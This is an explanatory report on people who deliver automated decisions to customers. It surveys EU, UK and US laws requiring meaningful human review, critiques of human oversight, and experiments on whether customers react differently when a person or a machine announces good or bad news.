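This arrangement lets someone independent of the company check whether the secret exists and whether the explanation matches the real calculation. CK could not check either of these without help. The list of other people's scores that the expert wanted would go through the same process.

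The weakness is that a customer usually has to complain or sue before anyone examines the decision. CK won a final ruling in 2019 in her dispute over a €10 phone contract, but the CJEU did not say what that ruling required until more than five years later. The case then had to return to Vienna, because the CJEU interprets the law and does not decide the dispute. Few people would go to such trouble for a phone contract, though later customers can use the CJEU's answer.

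### At the shop counter

Suppose a customer in a phone shop wants a contract, and the assistant says the system has refused it because of a credit check. The assistant is in a face-keeper role, presenting a decision they did not make. After these rulings, the customer can make several requests, but most of them have to go to someone other than the assistant.

| What the customer wants | Where to ask | What remains uncertain |
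|---|---|---|
| The reasons for a low score | The scoring company, if the operator relies strongly on its scores | How strong the reliance must be, and how detailed the explanation |
| Correction of wrong data | The company that holds the data | Whether the operator will then repeat the check |
| A person to look at the case again | The company responsible for the automated decision | How much time and override power this person must have |
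| The contract itself | The operator | Whether it will agree, since Article 22 doesn't require a favourable result |

It would help the assistant to know which company supplied the score. An operator could print the company's name and contact details on the refusal at very little cost, and the assistant would not have to invent an explanation.

Getting a person to review an automated decision is harder when two companies are involved. Article 22 provides for human intervention by the company responsible for the automated decision. If that is the scoring company, its employee may be able to correct the score but can't sign a phone contract, while the phone operator's manager can sign the contract but may not know what is wrong with the score. The customer could exercise the right in full and still have to persuade both companies. The CJEU did not have to address this, because OQ and CK were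 asking for information.

Article 22 will not cover many disputes at a counter or on a support line, because the decision must affect the person significantly. The CJEU did not discuss how high that threshold is in CK's case, but it treated the refusal of a €10 contract as an automated decision covered by the article. This suggests that the threshold isn't very high for credit checks, though a refused €10 refund might not meet it.

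The rule also stops applying if a person with real influence made the decision. A customer whom a manager turned down after reading the file has no right under Article 22 to have a second person look, even if the manager was careless or unfair. For a support agent who says "my manager has reviewed your case", the Amsterdam ruling suggests what to ask next: what did the manager look at, and could anything the customer said have changed the answer? The agent may not know, and the company doesn't have to produce its records on the phone. It might have to produce them for a regulator or a judge. (Newer statutes and proposals to amend Article 22 could change some of these answers.)

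## Laws that require a human who can change the outcome

Article 22 of the GDPR gives some people a right to human intervention in an automated decision but doesn't say how much power the human must have. Several newer laws are more specific. Depending on the law, the human must understand the software, look at certain information or be able to change the result. None of them sets a minimum time for a review, and neither do the American laws on insurance denials.

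A law that asks only for a person to be present would be satisfied with a face-keeper.

### California's test of human involvement

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations apply when a business uses software to make such a decision without human involvement. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), a human is involved only if they:

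- know how to use and interpret the software's output;
- review the output together with other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

The loan officer in Lee and colleagues' study, who could only relay a "yes" or "no", would fail the third condition and probably the first.

A business whose reviewer meets all three conditions falls outside the regulations. Littler, an employment law firm, suggests that employers consider arranging their decisions this way to avoid the extra work. The exemption gives businesses a better incentive than a ban on "solely" automated decisions would, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading anything else would fail the test. But customers lose the right to a notice about the software and an explanation of its logic, so they have little evidence to use if they suspect that the reviewer approves everything.

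An earlier draft would also have covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition after public comments, to simplify compliance and focus on higher-risk uses. It also removed insurance and essential goods and services from the list of covered decisions. It says it may revisit both choices.

When the regulations apply, a business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision. The business can instead let them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result, according to National Law Review. Under the text of this exception, copied in myctrl.tools' *7221(b)(1)(A)*, the reviewer "must consider the information provided by the consumer in support of their appeal".

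Someone who reviews a decision before it goes out doesn't have to hear from the customer. Suppose an applicant went bankrupt after a flood. A reviewer could read the credit file, understand the score and have full authority to approve the loan, yet never learn about the flood. If the software alone had refused the loan, the applicant could explain the flood in an appeal, and the reviewer would have to consider it. An automated refusal with a proper appeal may therefore serve this applicant better than a human decision would. Only people who appeal benefit, though, and few did in Medicare Advantage.

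The appeal reviewer doesn't have to speak to the customer either. A face-keeper could pass on the applicant's letter and later deliver the answer.

### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's statute, SB26-189, applies to software that materially influences an important decision, even if a person also takes part. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft due to take effect on 1 January 2027, give the example of an employer whose software recommends people for promotion. Two human reviewers check the recommendation, but the employer must still send an unsuccessful candidate a disclosure. In California, review by the same two people could have put the decision outside the state's regulations.

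The disclosure must arrive within 30 days and give the principal reasons for the decision. It must also accurately describe what the software and any human reviewers did. A letter therefore can't say that an employee reviewed the case if nobody did, although a very quick look could still count as a review. A company that can't explain how the software used someone's data doesn't comply.

The disclosure could provide some of what the bankers in Lee and colleagues' study lacked. If a particular fact led to an automatic refusal, the company must say so, for instance by stating that a credit score of 580 led to the automatic denial. That doesn't tell the applicant what score would have been enough. If information was missing, the company must say what it needed, but it doesn't have to accept new information unless the applicant asks for a human review.

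The company must provide that review and reconsider the decision only to the extent "commercially reasonable". A company might argue that a small decision isn't worth an employee's time, much as a former Cigna executive did about small medical claims. The right may therefore be weakest for small, frequent decisions, which people who front automated decisions often have to deliver.

### California's law on firing decisions

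California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. Under the requirements quoted in National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer "primarily relies" on one, it must direct a human to "corroborate the decision". The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that the software's output was only one factor among several and that no human check was necessary.

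If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The reviewer can therefore block the output even if their job doesn't give them the authority to reverse a dismissal. The employer can still dismiss the employee for other reasons.

The law is less clear about how thorough the check must be. The reviewer can use the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files and witness interviews. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. The employee's file may show that they were on protected leave, but the word "or" seems to let the reviewer check only the timecards, which would confirm the absences.

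After the decision, the employer must send a notice stating that it relied primarily on the software and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must also name someone who will inform the employee about the decision and their rights. The reviewer has some power over the outcome, but this contact needs none and could be fronting a decision made by others. The arrangement could work if the reviewer gives the contact proper notes, but the law doesn't require the two to speak.

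SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the official digest on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) page, though the article with the timecard example gives 1 January. The penalty is $500 per violation, and the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law. An earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages and covered the deactivation of gig workers' accounts. The final law excludes gig workers, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), so it wouldn't help a Californian driver in the position of those who sued Uber in Amsterdam.

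An EU directive on platform work does cover such drivers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to terminate a worker's account, and protects the staff who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. This protection matters because reviewers may have the authority to disagree but be afraid to use it, as STAT's reporting suggests was true of naviHealth's coordinators.

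### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It allows most such decisions, whereas the EU prohibits them unless an exception applies. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

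The Act gives little detail on what makes human involvement meaningful, though ministers can add more through regulations. AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, fills some of the gap, and called for more than a token gesture even before the Act. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh the software's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Someone who only fronts the software's decisions wouldn't meet that standard, but no court has yet settled how closely the Act's wording matches it.

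The EU's AI Act places duties on both the makers and the users of high-risk systems, including those that score people's credit, assess claims for public benefits or help employers dismiss staff. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that a person can interpret its output and override it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

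These duties would prevent someone who only fronts decisions from serving as the overseer, but the overseer doesn't have to be the person at the counter. Article 86 gives affected people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. An employee with no power over the result could deliver that explanation if someone had told them the reasons.

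EU legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it may have little practical effect until those duties apply.

The European Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. The new wording would list the situations in which a company may automate a significant decision. It would also make clear that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would help a lender that could employ loan officers but prefers software. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to it.

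| Law | What the reviewer must know or read | Power over the result | Would a face-keeper be enough? | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's regulations | How to interpret the output; other relevant information | Authority to change the decision | No | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's draft rules | The review must be "meaningful" | The company must reconsider, if commercially reasonable | For the disclosure, yes; for the review, probably not | Draft, planned for 1 January 2027 |
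| California's SB 947 | The software's data or other supporting information | Can block use of the output | As the contact, yes; as the reviewer, no | From 1 July 2027 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Set out in guidance | Set out in guidance | Not if courts follow the guidance | In force |
| EU AI Act | How to interpret the output | Authority to override it | For the explanation, yes; as the overseer, no | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later |

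### Rights to reach a person

Some other laws let customers get past a chatbot or recorded menu to a person, who may not be able to help them.

EU Directive 2023/2673 covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, for instance on a lender's website. Since June 2026, consumers dealing with a company's online tools have had a right to human intervention before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. Because the right is part of the directive's rules on explaining contracts properly, a well-informed employee with no power to change the terms could satisfy it. That may be enough for someone who doesn't understand the cost of a loan, but it won't do much for an applicant the lender has already refused.

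Spain's customer-service law, which parliament passed in December 2025, is broader. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms, which have a year to adapt. Customers can ask for a person instead of an automated system. Companies must answer 95 per cent of calls within three minutes on average and deal with complaints within 15 working days. The deadline makes complaints harder to ignore, but a company can still send a refusal on time, and the person who answers the phone may be unable to change the decision.

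The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bipartisan US Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would require companies to tell callers when they are speaking to AI and let them ask for a transfer to a human agent in the United States. The bill is partly meant to protect American jobs, which it would do even if the agent could not approve a refund.

These laws make it easier to reach the first human, but in Dukes and Zhu's model, the company saves money when customers give up between the first agent and a manager. A caller could reach a Level 1 agent within three minutes, hear that the agent can't pay, and then face a long wait for somebody who can. A right to speak to a person with authority over the request would help this caller more. It would also cost the company more, because managers would spend time on calls a junior agent could have resolved.

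### Green's case against human oversight

Even a reviewer with full authority may fail to notice the software's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two controversial types of risk assessment, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare in Allegheny County. They include the GDPR's limits on "solely" automated decisions and a Canadian rule that a human must make the final decision in high-risk cases.

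Green finds two flaws in these policies:

1. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, partly because they rely too much on the software's advice.
2. The policies make a poor algorithm seem safe to use. An agency can point to its human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm, and if something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

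The second flaw follows from the first. Reviewers would justify confidence in a system if they caught its errors. But if they usually miss them, their presence reassures the agency without preventing harm, and the reviewer becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

Green opposes letting software make government decisions alone. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which people examine the whole system before an agency uses it. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task and give evidence that any human oversight would work. The public would then see this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval.

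Robodebt shows why requiring a public justification could help. Welfare groups and lawyers would have had a chance to object to income averaging before the first letter went out. But the justification would have depended on honest information, which even Cabinet didn't get. The system Green describes would also be hard to apply to private companies, because voters don't normally approve a bank's lending software. A regulator could ask for similar evidence, but that would be a different system.

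Robodebt also complicates Green's first claim. The compliance officers who checked cases before the scheme did help prevent false debts, but they investigated the facts instead of judging whether an algorithm's output looked right. Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his criticism applies most directly to reviewers who confirm an output, and less to investigators who gather new evidence or appeal reviewers who hear from the customer.

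### Other reasons to involve a person

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite Green's survey and share his doubts about adding people to automated systems without much thought. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that software handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, and so adds a person. The combination may lack the strengths of both, because a person who watches software all day may stop paying attention and lose the skills needed to take over.

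The three law professors disagree about how good algorithms are, and take no joint position on whether a human or a machine should make a given decision. They advise stating what the human is for, then designing the job and the system around that. They list nine kinds of role, which the last column here applies to a face-keeper.

| Role | What the person does | Can a face-keeper do it? |
|---|---|---|
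| Corrective | Fixes errors, bias or a poor fit with the case | No, except by passing the case on |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | No |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons that make the decision legitimate | Only if someone supplies the reasons |
| Dignitary | Makes sure that people aren't treated as mere data | Partly, by listening and being honest |
| Accountability | Bears responsibility or blame | Yes, but often unfairly |
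| Stand-in | Represents human values, or shows that someone has acted | In appearance |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Only if the process waits for them |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that might otherwise disappear | Yes |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | Yes |

The list helps show what is wrong with a particular job. A loan officer who helps applicants with a form fills an interface role, and may do it well without any power over loans. Problems arise if the bank also expects the officer to justify refusals without being given the reasons, or tells applicants that staff will look at their circumstances without giving staff authority over the decision. The American call-centre bill creates a "warm body" role and perhaps an interface role. If legislators also wanted agents to correct mistakes, they would need to say so and give agents the means to do it.

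A more specific law could still fail for the reasons Green gives. Reviewers may go on missing errors even if a regulator defines their role as corrective. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend regulating the technology, the people and the organisation together, and draw lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. In practice, this could mean testing reviewers with cases that contain known errors. If they caught only 10 of 100 wrong refusals, their employer would have to change the job or the software, regardless of the reviewers' formal authority.

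The recent field experiment at Alibaba supports parts of both arguments. Human workers were better at making up for the AI's technical limits than at taking over when a customer was upset. They were more useful in one role than in the other, as one would expect from Crootof and colleagues' argument. Their success with technical limits is also more encouraging than Green's account, though they were finishing a task rather than judging someone else's decision.

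*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports, court documents and official statements to analyse 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system publicly or through official channels. It identifies six ways in which organisations respond. They may deny responsibility or play down the harm, defend the algorithm, restrict people's ability to challenge it, keep details secret to avoid scrutiny, make a limited concession, or delay.

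This fits Green's concern that organisations evade accountability, but it doesn't show that human oversight rules make evasion easier. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their sample can't show how often organisations respond in these ways. It probably also misses customers who argue with a clerk but take the complaint no further.

Pi and colleagues advise people to frame a challenge in terms of procedural rights and not just as a technical dispute. For example, an applicant may be unable to prove that a credit model is inaccurate, but under the California rules a regulator can ask whether the appeal reviewer read the applicant's letter and had the authority to approve the loan. The researchers also found that successes were often partial or reversible, and they treat carrying out a promised change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. A company might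 appoint a reviewer with full authority in January but by June give them 400 appeals a day, too many to consider properly.

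## Whether customers respond differently when a machine announces a decision

Laws on human review mostly leave companies free to choose who tells the customer the result. Experiments suggest that a refusal from a machine generally doesn't lower customers' ratings more than a refusal from a person. Managers tend to expect customers to take it worse from a machine, which would be a reason to keep somebody at the counter. The experiments offer much less evidence on whether customers go on to appeal. Appeals affect costs as well as customers, because in the invented call-centre example a bot saved money only if it didn't send too many extra callers to a manager.

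Deciding and announcing are separate jobs, so there are four combinations.

| | A person announces it | A machine announces it |
|---|---|---|
| A person decided | A loan officer assesses an application and tells the applicant the result | A manager turns down a refund, and a chatbot passes this on |
| A machine decided | A banker tells an applicant that the software has refused the loan (the face-keeper case) | A website refuses a loan seconds after the applicant clicks "submit" |

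An experiment that compares the loan officer with the website changes both who makes the decision and whether customers have someone to talk to, so either could explain a difference in their reactions. To find out what a person fronting the decision adds, researchers would have to compare the banker with the website, since software makes the decision in both cases.

### Applications for loans and memberships

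Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Thumbs Up or Down*, ran ten studies on applications for things like loans and memberships. They randomly assigned participants to be told that an employee or an algorithm had accepted or rejected their application, then asked what they thought of the company. The main comparison is therefore between human and machine deciders, regardless of who announces the decision.

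Participants thought less of the company when an algorithm, rather than a person, made a decision in their favor. The difference was smaller for unfavorable decisions. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, makes the slightly stronger claim that customers are equally unhappy with people and machines when the news is bad.

Managers had predicted almost the opposite. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?* describes interviews and surveys of managers in several industries. Most expected customers to mind a rejection more if it came from an algorithm, and to react to an acceptance in much the same way whether a person or an algorithm had decided.

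Yalcin and colleagues explain the result by how customers reason about the causes of a decision, which psychologists call attribution. Someone whose application an employee approves can take credit for it and think that the employee recognised their merits. This is harder after an algorithm's approval, which, as Rotterdam School of Management (2022) puts it, reduces the customer to a number like everyone else. After a refusal, people protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision-maker, which they find about as easy with an algorithm as with an employee.

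Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, sees some irony in this. If people believe that algorithms are more objective than employees, they should take an algorithm's approval as better evidence that they deserved it, but participants did not reason that way.

In one of the studies, participants applied to a country club that accepted everyone. They liked the club better when a person called Sam had reviewed their application than when a robot had. But they liked it about as much when the reviewer was an algorithm with the name Sam and a cartoon face as when it was the person.

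This evidence suggests that a company that keeps staff mainly to protect its reputation should have them make and deliver acceptances. American laws on insurance denials instead require a clinician to be involved in refusals, but those laws are meant to prevent wrong decisions, and customers' ratings of a company don't measure whether its decisions are correct.

### Prices for tickets and rides

In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) studied offers that were better or worse than the customer expected. Their example is a passenger who takes a ride downtown and then sees a return price three times as high. WXYZ, a Detroit television station, reports that the research covered concert tickets and ride prices.

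In these experiments, either an AI or a person offered customers a price. When the price was unexpectedly high, customers were more likely to buy and were more satisfied if the offer came from the AI. They responded better to a person when the price was unexpectedly low. The same agent appeared to set the price and present it, so the experiments compare the loan officer's situation with the website's.

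Science Says' *Bad news?*, a marketing newsletter's summary of the five experiments, gives the acceptance rates as ratios:

- People were 2.6 times as likely to accept an unexpectedly high price for a concert ticket from a plain bot as from a bot with a human name and picture.
- They were 1.25 times as likely to accept an unexpectedly high ride price when it came from an obvious bot.
- They were 1.17 times as likely to accept an unexpectedly low ticket price from a person as from a bot.

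The largest of these figures compares two bots, so it doesn't show that people are 2.6 times as willing to accept bad news from a machine as from a person. The ratios also don't show the actual rates, so 2.6 could mean an increase from 10 to 26 per cent or from 35 to 91 per cent.

Garvey and colleagues explain the results by what customers think the agent intends. Customers see greed when a salesperson charges too much and kindness when a salesperson offers a bargain. They attribute less of either motive to an AI, so they resent its bad offers less and give it less credit for good ones. They see stronger intentions in a humanlike AI, so they respond better to its good offers and worse to its bad ones.

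Garvey told the University of Kentucky that he wanted to know whether people have a "blind spot" that leads them to accept an offer from an AI that they would refuse from a human. The higher acceptance rate benefits the seller, but the customer has paid more than expected and may just have been less careful. The researchers themselves raise this as an ethical problem.

Garvey and colleagues recommend that companies use an AI to announce delays, cancellations, negative evaluations and rejections, although their experiments tested only prices. They also suggest that a company whose employees still deal with customers could bring in an AI just to disclose bad news. If a manager made the decision, this is the case in the table where a chatbot passes on a manager's refusal. Their explanation gives a reason to doubt that this would work once the customer knows about the manager, who does have intentions.

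### Decisions at work

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 people, mostly on decisions by employers. In the first, 177 students in Asia imagined being an intern disputing credit for a project with another intern. The decision-maker was either an HR manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data. The participant won both the credit and a job offer, or neither. In the second, 421 American adults imagined a similar dispute over a bonus.

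Participants rated on a seven-point scale how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated the AI than the manager.

| What was at stake | Participant won | Participant lost |
|---|---|---|
| Project credit and a job offer | 0.23 lower (not statistically significant) | 0.72 higher |
| Bonus | 0.31 lower (not statistically significant) | 0.53 higher |

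The outcome mattered more than who had decided. Participants who lost the bonus rated the manager 2.35 points lower than winners did. The drop for the AI was about 1.5 points.

Choi and Chao argue that people who get what they want have little reason to examine how the decision was made, while people who lose look more closely at the decision-maker. An AI seems fairer to them because they assume it has no emotions and therefore no personal bias. In the last experiment, a reminder that AI can be biased narrowed the difference.

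An unemotional process can still be wrong, as Robodebt's income averaging was. Customers who judge a decision by how impartial its maker is could miss an error like that.

The researchers also tested a disciplinary decision. Participants imagined that they had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift, and that their employer let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. In a sample of 248 Americans, and then in one of 638 people from other countries, participants judged the AI fairer than a human only when the decision was dismissal. As with prices, the effect may depend on how the decision compares with what people expect. Someone who has crashed while speeding may think that a suspension is about right.

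Most of these decisions were imaginary, but one minor decision was real. Students played a practice round of a dot-clicking game, which an AI or a research assistant supposedly assessed. Everyone was then told to play five more rounds. Those who thought an AI had decided this rated the decision as fairer, and the higher ratings were associated with better scores in the final round. The score measures effort, so it can't show whether students would have contested the decision given the chance.

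All of this concerns who makes the decision. Choi and Chao did not separately vary who announced the decision, so their comparison does not include a manager who passes on one made by an AI.

### How the three results fit together

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Yalcin and colleagues | Person does better | Smaller difference |
| Garvey and colleagues | Person does better | Machine does better |
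| Choi and Chao | No clear difference | Machine does better |

In every row, the machine does better relative to a person when the news is bad than when it is good. The results differ on whether the machine does better than the person when the news is bad.

The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Yalcin and colleagues asked what participants thought of the company, Garvey and colleagues asked whether they would buy, and Choi and Chao asked whether the decision-maker was fair. An applicant could consider an algorithm impartial and still think badly of the bank that used it.

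The kind of news may also matter. A loan refusal is a judgement about the applicant, who wants to protect their self-esteem and can blame either a person or a machine. A high price is not a judgement about the customer, but the seller gains from it, so the customer has reason to suspect greed. A loan officer usually gains nothing from refusing an application, so having a machine announce the refusal would remove less suspicion of greed.

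These explanations predict different reactions to a refusal that benefits the company, such as a denied refund or insurance claim. If customers mainly think about the company's motives, they should take the refusal better from a machine. If they mainly want somebody to blame for a judgement about themselves, whether a person or a machine delivers it should make little difference. Many people in face-keeper roles deliver refusals of this kind, so testing this case would be useful.

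A bank shouldn't expect customers to like it more because a machine turned them down, even though Garvey and colleagues list rejections among the jobs suited to an AI. But it also has no strong reason to fear that the machine will make things worse, at least in customers' ratings.

People's responses also depend on the type of task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 American online experiment by Min Kyung Lee in which people thought algorithms and managers were about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling. For hiring and evaluating workers, they thought algorithms were less fair than managers and felt worse about them. They thought algorithms lacked intuition and that being evaluated by one was dehumanising.

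Choi and Chao acknowledge such findings and point out that a machine's lack of feelings can count for or against it. People who fear prejudice may welcome it, while people with unusual circumstances may fear that the machine won't take those circumstances into account. The bank customers who went bankrupt after a flood or a medical emergency had good reason to fear this.

### Whether the results have aged

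Garvey and colleagues did their research by 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Their explanation depends on customers seeing AI as a machine without motives. Current assistants chat fluently and often have human names, so customers may now attribute more intentions to them. If so, AI's advantage in delivering bad news should shrink.

Recent experiments with robots suggest that the difference persists. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025), a person or a robot offered 855 participants a discount of 5 or 85 per cent in a simulated car purchase. People often suspect a hidden drawback, or "phantom cost", in an offer that is too generous. Participants thought the robot was less self-interested than the human salesperson and so suspected fewer phantom costs.

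*Too good to be true* (2024) describes a possible exception to the advice that people should deliver good news. In the experiment, a person or a robot offered participants a free cookie, sometimes with $2 for taking it. On a seven-point scale, their average willingness to accept was 3.69 for the robot and 2.17 for the person. When the offer included money, they suspected the person of more hidden reasons.

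That contradicts the advice but fits the explanation behind it. When a person makes an offer, customers read intentions into it, so a moderately good offer looks kind and an extravagant one looks like a trick. Both impressions are weaker when a machine makes the offer. A company with surprisingly good news might therefore do worse by sending an employee than by using software, if customers can't see why it is being so generous.

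A more recent experiment on bad news, by Clajus and Stricker (2026), compared human and AI communication in debt collection among 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Both work for PAIR Finance, a Berlin company with a commercial interest in how people respond to debt collection. Their experiment concerns who communicates with the customer, whereas Choi and Chao's experiments concern who decides.

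Participants considered contact with a human debt collector fairer and were more inclined to reciprocate, but they thought AI was more efficient. Their trust in the two did not differ. The human collector aroused more empathy but made people feel more stigmatised, presumably because another person then knew about the debt.

The fairness result is the opposite of Choi and Chao's for unfavourable decisions. Both could be right if people value impartiality in whoever decides and courtesy in whoever tells them. If the two effects added up, customers would see it as fairest for a machine to decide and a person to announce the decision, which is the face-keeper case. But effects from separate experiments don't necessarily add up, and these experiments concerned different kinds of bad news.

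### What the larger reviews add

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis, combined 440 effects from earlier experiments with 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, participants responded slightly less favourably to AI than to people, by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen participant who dealt with a person would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen participant who dealt with AI about 56 per cent of the time.

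Some researchers argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how it is studied. *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school of one of these researchers, suggests that attitudes may be shifting in AI's favour.

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 effects from 327 studies with 281,954 respondents, and analysed customers' thoughts and feelings separately from their behaviour. Customers tended to view robots, chatbots and algorithms less favourably than human agents, but chose them or bought from them about as readily. The ratings in the Alibaba field experiment showed a somewhat similar mismatch.

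Gelbrich and colleagues also found that the conditions that help one type of machine may not help another. A feature that makes a robot more acceptable may have no effect on how customers see a loan algorithm, or may even make them like it less. The findings about the cookie-offering robot and the cartoon Sam may therefore not apply to a bank's software.

The averages cover tasks as different as serving coffee and deciding on loans, and they can hide the pattern in the smaller experiments. Suppose customers rate a machine 0.3 points lower than a person when the news is good and 0.3 points higher when it is bad. With equal numbers of each, the average difference would be zero, even though the choice of messenger affects the ratings in both cases.

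### What customers assume when nobody tells them

In most of these experiments, participants knew who had made the decision, which real customers often aren't told. Choi and Chao excluded people who couldn't remember this, along with those who hadn't followed the instructions, which removed 66 of the 243 students in their first experiment.

In one of Yalcin and colleagues' studies, customers who were told nothing about the decision-maker assumed that it was a person, according to Rotterdam School of Management. The result supports the concern in *Strange Loops* that people overestimate human involvement. Customers who hear a decision from an employee are probably at least as likely to make this mistake, though the study did not examine such conversations.

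A company's incentive to correct the mistake depends on whether the decision was favourable. It may lose some goodwill by disclosing that software approved an application, but customers may think a refusal fairer if they learn that software made it, provided the company doesn't also remind them that AI can be biased. A company that could choose would therefore do best to mention the software only in its refusals. Laws such as Colorado's, which requires disclosure after an unfavourable decision, would not prevent this.

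Explaining a decision may matter more to customers than saying who made it. *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports five experiments with 2,535 people on decisions that algorithms make on consumers' behalf. Participants were less satisfied with an algorithm's decisions than with a person's because they considered the algorithm's decisions less transparent and so trusted them less. Satisfaction rose when participants could see the information that had gone into the decision.

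In four more experiments, with 3,121 people, participants saw algorithms as less biased than humans but still trusted human decisions more. They valued a person's capacity for emotion more than they minded the person's bias. This preference for humans weakened or disappeared in tasks where emotions seem irrelevant, such as handling data. The results are a further reason not to equate perceived impartiality with satisfaction.

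A bank could try showing refused applicants the income and debts the software used, which might satisfy them better than an apology alone. But the dissertation tested decisions made for consumers, not refusals, so the bank would need to check whether the benefit carries over.

### A person who announces a machine's decision

None of these experiments compares a human messenger with a machine messenger when software has made the decision, so none isolates the face-keeper case. They do cover two similar situations.

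Yalcin and colleagues found that telling customers a person monitored the algorithm did not close the gap between their reactions to acceptances by an algorithm and by a person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers think employees have to take an active part in the decision if companies want customers to respond better. The finding may not apply to people who front automated decisions, because customers deal with them directly, while the monitor in this study worked out of sight, like the doctors who signed Cigna's denials in batches.

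The finding also doesn't settle whether an offer of human review would make a refusal seem fairer. A monitor whom customers can't contact doesn't help them after the decision, whereas the reviewer required by California's appeal rules must read their letter and can reverse the result. Customers who were refused have more reason to value this than those who got what they wanted.

The cartoon Sam is the other similar case, because customers saw a human face on a machine's decision. Sam improved reactions to an acceptance, and a real employee might too. For bad news, the experiments on prices suggest the opposite. If a human name and picture make a bot's high price less acceptable, a real employee could also make a refusal by software less acceptable.

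How customers respond would depend largely on whether they see the employee as separate from the decision. Some cashiers in Moradi and colleagues' study created this separation by blaming the self-checkout machine. If this works at a bank, an employee could deliver bad news without seeming greedy; otherwise, the customer may suspect that the employee could have helped but chose not to.

The car-buying experiment offers a clue. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, participants' suspicion extended beyond the agent they were dealing with to the product and the agent's manager. People can evidently look past whoever is speaking to them and think about the motives of those behind the offer. The manager of a face-keeper might therefore attract suspicion even when the software has no motives of its own. (Whom people blame when a decision turns out to be wrong is a separate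 question, with its own experiments.)

Clajus and Stricker's results suggest that a human messenger would have mixed effects. Someone refused a loan might find a sympathetic banker fairer than an automatic message, but might also be embarrassed that the banker knows. Some customers would probably prefer to read the refusal alone and speak to somebody afterwards if they had questions. A bank could offer this without changing who makes the decision.

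### Acceptance and appeals

Customers who accept a refusal more calmly may also be less likely to appeal it. If announcing refusals by machine improved a company's ratings, it could therefore also leave more customers with uncorrected mistakes.

Choi and Chao describe acceptance as taking an outcome without challenging it, but their measure was narrower. In the experiment about a bonus, for example, they asked participants to rate how acceptable the decision was from 1 to 7. Someone might find a refusal fairly acceptable and still appeal because appealing is free, or be furious and give up because the form is too long.

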